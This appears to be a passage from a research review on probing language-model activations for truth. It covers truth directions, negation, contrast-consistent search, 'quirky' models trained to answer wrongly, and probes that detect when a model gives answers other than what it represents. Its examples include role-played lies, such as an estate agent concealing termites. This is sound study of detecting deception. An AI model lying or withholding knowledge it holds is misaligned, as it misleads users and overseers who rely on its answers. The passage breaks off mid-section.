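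*Truth is Universal* also tests the classifier on lies in role-play. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites and tells a buyer that it knows of no bug problem. The classifier sorted 49 clear lies and 55 truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The paper's conference slides give a slightly lower 93.8% for the classifier. This is impressive transfer from simple facts, but the prompt mentions the termites, so a signal for contradicting the prompt could also produce this result.

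*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), an independent researcher's study of small models, reports a particularly clear inversion. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction derived from plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain facts but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The truth directions for plain and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415, so they were partly opposed. If they were equally long, |t_P|² was about 2.4 times |t_G|², and the formula therefore predicts an inversion.

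Vicidomini then took pairs of true and false statements, some plain and some negated, and looked for the direction along which the pairs differed most, without using labels for negation. This direction almost coincided with t_P (cosine 0.959) and was only weakly aligned with t_G (cosine 0.157). So even when two statements differ in truth, the largest difference between their activations may be something else.

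### From early layers to late ones

The share of truth-related variation that each direction explains changes from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues measured these shares in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, where Bürger's team had worked, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling.

This fits the inversion on negated city statements in layers 4 to 10. The probe's accuracy recovers in the middle layers, where the model has apparently combined the link between city and country with the word "not". Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing and not a universal feature of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of the same development in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, where the directions for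 plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that failures on negation come more from the language model than from the probe. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on negated statements about the same subject. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. As a control, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, and the AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned in training.

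However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and tested only one layer of each model. In the smaller models this was layer 12 or 13, close to the point where the two directions are equally strong in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of these models may have a consistent truth direction a few layers later. But an early layer cannot explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used layers near the end of their model. That failure could be due to the older model, the more flexible probe or the more varied statements, and nobody has yet separated these explanations.

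Probes trained on simple statements also transferred to "and" and "or" statements in Llama-3.1-8B, again by the lenient standard of an AUROC above 0.5. The "or" statements were noticeably harder for three of the six subjects.

### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues created nine tasks that need different numbers of steps. Tasks F0 to F5 are factual and all concern the locations of cities, so the harder ones require more processing but no new kind of knowledge. Tasks A1 to A3 are equations, and the false ones are off by 1 to 10. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in layer-25 activations that lies along each task's truth direction.

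| Task | Example | Separation of true from false by the task's own probe | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | The city of Paris is in France. | AUROC close to 1 | 17.0% |
| F1 | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | AUROC close to 1 | 13.6% |
| F2 | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | AUROC close to 1 | 29.3% |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | AUROC close to 1 | 3.3% |
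| F4 | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | AUROC 0.82 | 1.1% |
| F5 | A list of six cities, with the claim that exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece | Weak: the two groups almost coincide in a plot | 1.1% |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | AUROC about 0.65 at layer 12, strong by layer 25 | 1.0% |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Weak: the two groups overlap in a plot | 0.7% |
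| A3 | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | AUROC 0.59 when the prompt asks for a verdict | 0.5% |

The last column shows how much of the variation each direction accounts for, not how well it separates true statements from false ones. The direction for A1 separates true from false equations even though it accounts for only 1% of the variation.

A model can solve task F3 without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country, as in F2. This shortcut fails with three cities, and the AUROC dropped when the researchers lengthened the list to three. Lengthening it to four or five changed the AUROC little further, so the difficulty seems to come from counting itself.

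Low scores on the hardest tasks are weak evidence about whether a model has a concept of truth. A model that has not calculated (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) by the end of the equation cannot yet represent whether the equation is true. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, and their harder statements are also longer. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model, which could write out the intermediate steps first.

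The transfer results are more informative. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, although a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82. The activations therefore contain information about whether the count is right, but mostly not along the direction that separates true from false statements about two cities. This counts against a single truth direction, though the F4 probe may be detecting mismatched numbers rather than a second kind of truth signal. However, a probe trained on one-step sums reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple geographical tasks, F0 to F2. Statements about sums and city locations have little in common apart from being right or wrong, so this is some of the best evidence for a shared direction.

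### Asking for a verdict

Poulis and colleagues also placed the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the truth directions found with this instruction were almost at right angles to those found without it. Different wordings of the instruction produced similar directions. With instructions, transfer from one-step sums to F0–F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and transfer from two-step sums, which had been poor, rose to 0.96. Transfer to the counting tasks remained poor.

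A nonsense line such as "Green table running bright." also changed the directions, but less, and it did not improve transfer in the same way. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, but leaving out the word "Answer" brought the directions back close to those for plain statements. This may be because the cue makes the model prepare a reply. The probe might then detect the coming "yes" or "no" rather than a label that the model attaches to every statement it processes. Such a signal could be very accurate and still be absent when the model uses a fact without being asked about it.

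### Beyond cities

City locations are an unusually uniform subject. Vicidomini compared a single direction with a full probe on more varied facts, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". On 45 pairs of common facts, the single direction had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for the full probe. On CounterFact, a broader collection, the scores were 0.792 and 0.854. The model could correctly complete only 32% of a sample of these facts, so much of the weakness may be due to facts it had not learned. When Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the single direction scored only 0.638 and the full probe 0.841, so the single direction missed much of the information available in the mixed material.

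The study then fitted separate directions for 33 relations, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, in 14 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The pattern of angles between these directions was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after a correction for measurement noise. The pattern was absent at the input, before the first layer, so the models' processing must create it. But in 2% to 31% of the possible sets of three relations, depending on the model, the directions conflicted however one chose their signs. Some of these conflicts are probably noise from relations the models know little about. Even so, the results fit a family of related directions better than one direction that works equally well for every relation.

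Bao and colleagues also acknowledge that probes probably capture the overlap between "widely accepted human beliefs" and objective facts, because models learn by imitating human text. Negating city statements or joining them with "and" does not separate these beliefs from facts, since a probe that tracks consistent opinions would pass such tests too. Counting tasks help slightly more, because hardly anyone has an opinion about how many cities on an arbitrary list are in Germany. A probe that tracks claims people often repeat should fail these tasks, but one that tracks what a well-informed person would conclude should still pass.

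## Searching for truth without an answer key

All the probes described so far learned from labels people wrote. Such a probe may just learn what those people accept as true, and nobody can label questions that no one can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. They reasoned that truth obeys certain logical rules, and that few other things a model represents are likely to. If so, a direction in the activations that obeys the rules is probably a truth direction.

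### How contrast-consistent search works

The method turns each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". One text must be true and the other false, but the method uses no labels showing which is true. The language model produces an activation for each text.

The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" texts. A logistic probe then assigns a probability p⁺ to the "Yes" text and p⁻ to the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

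L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the loss also includes a confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is small only when at least one probability is close to zero. The method then averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to answer the question. The table shows four possible results for the question about cats.

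| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Probability that cats are mammals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The last row gives the wrong answer but has the same loss as the first, so the loss cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used an answer key for this one choice, picking whichever end gave the higher accuracy on the test labels. They suggested that conjunctions could replace the answer key, presumably because "A and B" is true less often than A alone.

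The method was exciting because it might work on questions whose answers no human knows. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a commentary on the paper, describes the hope that unsupervised methods would be less likely to recover just "what a human would say".

In the first tests, contrast-consistent search was 71.2% accurate on average across five models and ten datasets. Choosing the answer the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for any general preference for one answer, was 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7% accurate. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each test question, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while contrast-consistent search stayed above 80%. This suggested that the model still represented correct answers that it did not give. But a prefix of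 correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual format may have caused the drop, rather than the false answers.

### Many properties fit equally well

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth at all. Take any yes-no property of questions, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it does not, and imagine a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

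[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0

The consistency term is zero because h cancels out, and the confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and it answers "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters. There are 2^1000 ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each has a probe with zero loss. Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect probes, using a slightly corrected loss. For any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

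The proof shows that these probes exist in principle. It doesn't show that training would find them or that a linear probe can express them, although one usually can on a small dataset. So if the method does find truth, something other than the loss must explain why, such as truth being unusually prominent in the activations.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of both texts in half of the pairs, and "Shed" to both texts in the other half. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the method's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. They trained each probe 50 times from different random starting weights, and in a substantial number of runs the method distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

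Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so the probe can't get a low loss by detecting that word alone. If it gave 1 to every text with "Banana", those pairs would have p⁺ = p⁻ = 1, for a loss of 2. The probe has to combine the added word with the answer, for example by giving a high score to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". The activations evidently contain this combination in a form that a linear probe can read.

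In a more realistic experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion, and their predictions depended little on the review. The effect was weaker in a model further trained to follow instructions, and became clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation than the probes having found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Alice's opinion and the proposed answer each contain the word "positive" or "negative", so a probe could just be detecting whether the two words match. The prompt also describes Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees, so even if the probe did track an opinion, it could be either hers or everyone's.

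They tried to avoid the matching problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, always choosing the wrong topic for texts about companies. On those texts, almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search gave Alice's answer, while two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic. However, the texts in each pair ended with a report of what Alice says, such as "Alice says 'Choice 1'". Within the story, the true report is the one that gives her wrong answer, so a probe for whether the report is true should agree with her.

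The banana experiment is the clearest evidence that the method can miss truth altogether. The experiments with Alice are weaker evidence that the method finds beliefs.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test in which the model's answer can differ from the correct one. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the "Bob" condition, the model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and it judges film and product reviews by whether they contain words from a list of positive words. They trained one model for each combination of 8 base models and 12 datasets, 96 in total.

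The main test was difficult. The researchers trained probes only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then applied them to hard questions with Bob in the prompt, where the models had learned to give Bob's answers. They measured how much of the possible improvement each probe achieved:

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

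| Probe | Training labels | Share recovered, trained on Alice's easy questions | Share recovered, trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | Yes | 75% | Not tested |
| Difference of averages on pairs | Yes | 72% | Not tested |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | Yes | 68% | Not tested |
| Contrast-consistent search | No | 54% | 15% |
| Top principal component of pair differences | No | 54% | 36% |

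When the training questions were not limited to easy ones, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap. These results come from middle layers. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give.

The method without labels did much worse when the additional data was included, although it should have had an advantage on the full set of questions because it can train on those that people cannot label. The names "Alice" and "Bob" may have interfered in the same way as "Banana" and "Shed". In one model, using many different prompt formats also reduced the share recovered by contrast-consistent search from 67% to about zero. Ending every prompt with a question about whether the statement was factually correct brought it back to 52%.

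The probes trained with labels give better evidence about truth. They recovered correct answers when the model was about to give wrong ones, so they were not just detecting the answer the model was about to give. They also did not follow Bob's point of view. In one dataset, the prompt asks whether Bob thinks a city is in the Northern hemisphere, and Bob counts every city with an eastern longitude as northern. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap there, so it mostly followed geography.

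These results do not separate truth from consensus, because Alice's answers agree with both. The dataset on capitals could have helped, since Bob treats the largest city in each region as its capital, a mistake people actually make. But the floor and ceiling for that dataset were 0.89 and 0.93, too close for a meaningful result.

### Why consistency cannot single out truth

Truth, the consensus view and one person's view can all satisfy the same logical rules. Suppose a bridge is open, but most residents think it is closed. The table shows how contrast-consistent search would score four signals for the statement "The bridge is open".

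| Signal | Open | Not open | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of residents who hold each view | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 |
| A cautious engineer | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| A stubborn resident | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 |

All four are perfectly consistent. The confidence term favours certainty, so the stubborn resident, who is wrong, gets a lower loss than the engineer, who is right. Adding rules for "and" and "or" would still not exclude a person with consistent false beliefs or a weighted average of consistent people.

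Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such points of view. Tracking the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs could pass a consistency test. Burns had suggested that there would be only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one was the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, though neither side has counted them. Even with a short list, researchers would have trouble identifying the model's own knowledge if the features agreed on every question that people can check.

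This argument leaves open whether one of the features is truth. Tracking reality separately from what people say about it may well be useful to a model, but consistency alone cannot identify the feature that does this.

### Later attempts

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the loss separately. On statements about cities, the full method was 99% accurate in a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The confidence term alone gave 98%, and the consistency term alone gave 70%. Their explanation is that a direction along which activations hardly vary produces probabilities near 0.5 for every statement, so it is consistent without being informative. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with more variation. This also explains why the method often behaves like principal component analysis, which finds the direction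 of greatest variation. In the original experiments, principal component analysis on the differences within pairs was 70.1% accurate, about one point below contrast-consistent search.

Schouten and Bloem replaced the loss with a calculation that ranks directions by how strongly they reverse between the two texts of a pair. If one direction stands out, the pairs probably differ in a single respect. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, two directions stood out. The top one tracked whether the proposed answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second identified the correct answer with 70% accuracy. Researchers can use the ranking to see that the data contain more than one candidate direction, but Schouten and Bloem had to examine examples and use labels to discover what each one tracked.

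*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distractions by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. This can help with features like an inserted word, but on a set of general claims, the accuracy of contrast-consistent search with this correction still varied with the prompt, from 0.65 to 0.76. The researchers conclude that their correction does not separate general knowledge from simulated knowledge, which a model uses to play a character.

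Another approach uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. It searches for a set of true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested this on pairs of poems, with a hidden rule that the better poem was the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, as the researchers expected, because nothing in the model connects a poem's quality with the sun. This approach can recover only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

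The most thorough test so far is by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge solutions to school mathematics problems and added irrelevant features to the prompts. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points when a character agreed with one of the solutions, but less than 5 when a solution had extra punctuation and less than 2 when it was in a different tense. Someone's agreement apparently influences the model much more than punctuation does.

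They also used real political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning, so they did not need to insert a distraction. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, the predictions of almost every method matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, including those of a probe trained on labeled number comparisons. Only combinations of many principal components avoided the problem, but these did not perform reliably on the other tests.

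In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with claims about political values. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the values, but the methods were about equally confident about both. This result fits poorly with the idea that the methods detect a signal for settled fact, although the researchers note that the mixture was artificial. They also warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would mainly use these methods on questions that have no answer key.

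## Signals that predict correct answers on question benchmarks

Researchers can use benchmarks with answer keys to train a probe that predicts whether a model's answer to a question matches the key. The label for each question depends on the model, whereas a probe that classifies finished statements, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", uses the same labels for every model. If one model names Canberra as the capital and another names Sydney, the question is labelled correct for the first model and incorrect for the second.

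A probe can predict whether a model's answers are correct without detecting truth, because some questions are harder than others. The small models in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) answered 62.2% of the questions correctly in one category, 33.3% in another and 19.5% in a third, so a probe could do well by recognising the category. Activations improved the predictions by at most 3 percentage points over the best method using only prompt features, and this gain was within the noise. The paper suggests this is because correctness depends on the world and the model need not represent it, whereas the model itself determines whether it refuses or invents an answer, so its activations must reflect that.

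### Where answer keys come from

People decide which answers on a benchmark count as correct. For TruthfulQA, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote all 817 questions, along with true and false reference answers and a supporting source for each question, such as a Wikipedia page. They looked for questions that some people would answer falsely. They tested a first set on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

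Their standard for a true claim was "the literal truth about the real world", so they counted claims that are true only within a tradition, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", as false. Ying and colleagues counted a claim about Frodo as true because it is true in the novel. Both choices are reasonable, but probes trained on the two answer keys learn slightly different properties.

"No comment" also counts as truthful under the key, since it asserts nothing false. A model that always gave this reply would get a perfect score for truthfulness, so Lin and colleagues separately rated how informative the answers were. To check the key, they asked one outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer for 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with the key on 7% of them. A second person answered 250 questions with internet access, and 6% of those answers were false according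 to the key. Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these disagreements were mistakes made in haste.

The best language model tested in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for the second outside researcher. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions was probably not the main problem.

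These scores are now outdated, but researchers still use the answer key to study activations. Unlike statements about cities, the key is useful here because it deliberately separates facts from popular misconceptions. It does not separate facts from what reference works say, because those works are the authority for its answers.

### When the model and the key disagree about a word

Even a carefully checked answer key can mark an answer wrong when the model has the facts right. For example, two people who agree on all the facts about tomatoes may still disagree about whether to call a tomato a fruit or a vegetable. Philosophers call this a metalinguistic disagreement, meaning one about how to use a word.

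Allen and Groth (2025), in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, looked for disagreements about meaning using 250 statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They gave nine models each statement with a related Wikipedia summary and asked them to judge the statement and give a reason. Wikidata served as the answer key, so every rejection of a statement counted as an error. GPT-4o then judged whether the model's reason showed a disagreement about meaning.

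Claude 3 Haiku rejected the statement that chocolate is made from sugar, on the grounds that sugar is added to sweet chocolate but is not a primary ingredient. Its answer may well differ from Wikidata only in what "made from" covers, not in how factories make chocolate. It also rejected the statement that James II was "followed by" Mary II, because she replaced him after he was deposed.

On average, the models rejected 24.6% of the statements. GPT-4o found a disagreement about meaning in 9.7% of all cases, or about two fifths of the rejections. The exact share is unreliable because no person checked GPT-4o's judgements, and Allen and Groth acknowledge that some of these cases may be ordinary errors. The rejection about James II looks like an ordinary error, because replacing a king seems to count as following him.

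A probe trained to predict such errors would have to group disagreements about the word "made" with real mistakes about chocolate. This makes a low score harder to interpret. It could also make a model's signal for truth look worse than it is, because the signal might be right about the facts as the model understands the sentence.

### Accuracy and consistency

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about what these predictors learn. The researchers trained ten relatively small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. For each model, the researchers jointly trained a small set of extra weights and a linear probe on the model's final activations. They then tested the models on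 whole topics held out of training, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

They compared the predictions with two quantities. For a question with M options, let pⱼ be the probability the model gives to option j. Then

accuracy = p(correct option)

consistency = 1 − H/log M, where H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is therefore 1 if the model always chooses the same option and 0 if it gives every option the same probability. Calculating it doesn't require an answer key.

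Suppose the question is how much of their brains people use, and the options are a tenth, a quarter, half and practically all. The last option is correct. The table shows five possible models.

| Model | A tenth | A quarter | Half | Practically all | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has the popular misconception | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
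| Hesitates between the misconception and the truth | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hesitates between two wrong answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Has no idea | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two models are equally consistent, although one is always right and the other always wrong. A predictor based on consistency would assign both the same confidence.

Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy; after training, the correlation was 0.73 on held-out topics. On most subjects, however, the predictions matched consistency more closely than accuracy, so the increase may overstate the gain in self-knowledge. When Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions and tested it on other medical topics, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was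 confident about many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, although its accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The held-out arithmetic topic was easy multiplication, however, and the training questions included harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction. To see whether this similarity mattered, Yax and colleagues tested every model on every dataset and calculated

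Δr = r(accuracy, prediction) − r(consistency, prediction)

where r is the correlation. A positive value means that the predictions follow accuracy more closely. Models trained on arithmetic scored +0.23 on arithmetic but −0.14 on the academic and medical questions. Models trained on the academic or medical questions averaged −0.13 across all the datasets. Among individual questions too, the predictions were closer to accuracy for questions that resembled the training data and closer to consistency for the others.

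Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn to estimate how concentrated their own answers are, which works on any subject. They suggest that the models also learn how often they answer familiar kinds of question correctly, as an outside observer could. The models learned the first skill early in training and the second later. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, its predictions still followed consistency, so the consistency signal is not just a trace of the model's upcoming output. However, most of the advantage in predicting accuracy on arithmetic disappeared.

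This is fairly strong evidence against an easily read, general signal for correctness, at least in these models. The training rewarded predictions of accuracy, so the models would have benefited greatly from a signal that separated knowledge from confident misconceptions on every subject. But they made their predictions before answering, and a signal might appear only once there is an answer to assess. They also could not reason in writing, and doing so might have exposed some errors.

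Consistency may still be a good indicator of belief, since people are confident about their misconceptions too. Yax and colleagues cite a study in which people's confidence in what they perceived also followed self-consistency more than accuracy. The result for models is evidence against the idea that a model has another way to check its firm beliefs against the facts.

A similar pattern appeared in conversations. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. The score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct trivia questions where the model repeated its wrong answer after the user asked again. So the probe seems to have tracked whether the model would stick to its answer. Results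 from Llama-3-8B gave some support for this, but the pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models.

### Whether activations contain more than answers show

If a model represents the correct answer but often gives a different one, probes should predict correctness better than any measure calculated from its output. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that this is the case. They let four models answer freely and found that probes worked best on the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table compares the AUROC of these probes with that of the best output-based method, which used either the answer's token probabilities or the model's own judgment of whether its answer was correct.

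| Task | Mistral-7B-Instruct: output | Mistral-7B-Instruct: probe | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: output | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to (Winobias) | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Orgad and colleagues also generated 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This improved accuracy on all three tasks, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or was split between two. The correct answer was among the 30, so the model could produce it but did not do so reliably.

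However, the probes' advantage over the output-based method mostly disappeared when Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one task and tested it on another. The scores were usually above chance but rarely better than those of the output-based method. The main exceptions were tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth". But a model could also have several ways of assessing answers without having several notions of truth, just as a mechanic and a proofreader use different methods to find errors without meaning different things by "error". The probes may also have learned which questions in each dataset are hard.

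The earlier *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gave a more modest explanation of why probes do better than models' direct answers. It attributed much of their advantage to better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. The study tested two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points, but cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on two of them.

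The comparison was also uneven, because the probes had learned from many labelled examples and the models had not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL itself on correct answers, its direct answers scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on two datasets and 1.7 points lower on the third.

The size of a reported gain also depends on the baseline. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a direction from only 50 labelled questions and used it to choose between possible answers. This raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B on a science test from 48% to 80%. The 48% baseline scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its text, without the alternatives in the prompt. A correct answer can score low this way just because its wording is unusual.

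Across the five models, the gains ranged from about 10 to 32 percentage points on the science test and from 38 to 52 on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare the direction with the model's answers on an ordinary multiple-choice exam, in which the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. Their results therefore show an advantage over one way of reading the model's answers, which may not be the best.

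The larger gains on TruthfulQA would be expected if models represented the facts but repeated popular misconceptions. They could also result from how the benchmark was built. Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because a language model got them wrong, which puts any method based on output probabilities at a disadvantage. They also wrote the reference answers, so a direction trained on 50 of their questions could pick up differences in how they phrase true and false answers. A classifier that sees only the text, as Garg proposed for other datasets, could test this.

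The TruthfulQA direction also seems specific to that benchmark. In three small models, a direction trained on TruthfulQA raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 38 to 45 points, but a direction trained on the science test raised it by only 5 to 13. In two of the three models, the two directions were almost at right angles. The science direction did not improve freely written answers to trivia questions. Using it to choose among five answers gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's first choice and 46.7% for a perfect selector.

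In comparisons that make fuller use of the output, adding activations has produced real but mostly small gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to a strong output-based method raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the output-based method was already close to perfect, the gains were below 0.005. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal in activation probes across 14 models. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training, and Carmichael argues that what remains can reveal confident errors that the output does not.

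Activations can contain information that a model does not use well in its answers. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on activations for a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model did in words, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model. But a linear model could estimate a region's average income from a representation of its location and industries, even if the language model did not represent the figure itself, let alone whether a claim about it is true.

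Confident misconceptions are the hardest test for a truth signal, and probes do worst on them. Orgad and colleagues sorted trivia questions by how each model answered them over 30 attempts, then trained probes to recognise the categories. The probes identified questions that produced many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. This is better than chance, so the activations contain some information about these consistent errors, but much less than about the model's uncertainty.

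## Five kinds of truth, and what the user expects

A probe trained on one benchmark often fails on another. Language models may use different signals to assess different kinds of claim, or researchers may have trained their probes on too narrow a range of text. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues argue that both are partly right, because some directions in a model's activations separate true from false in nearly every domain, others work in only one, and many fall in between.

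### Statements that are true for different reasons

Ying and colleagues used five datasets. The table gives an example of each, although the broken promise in the last row is an invented case.

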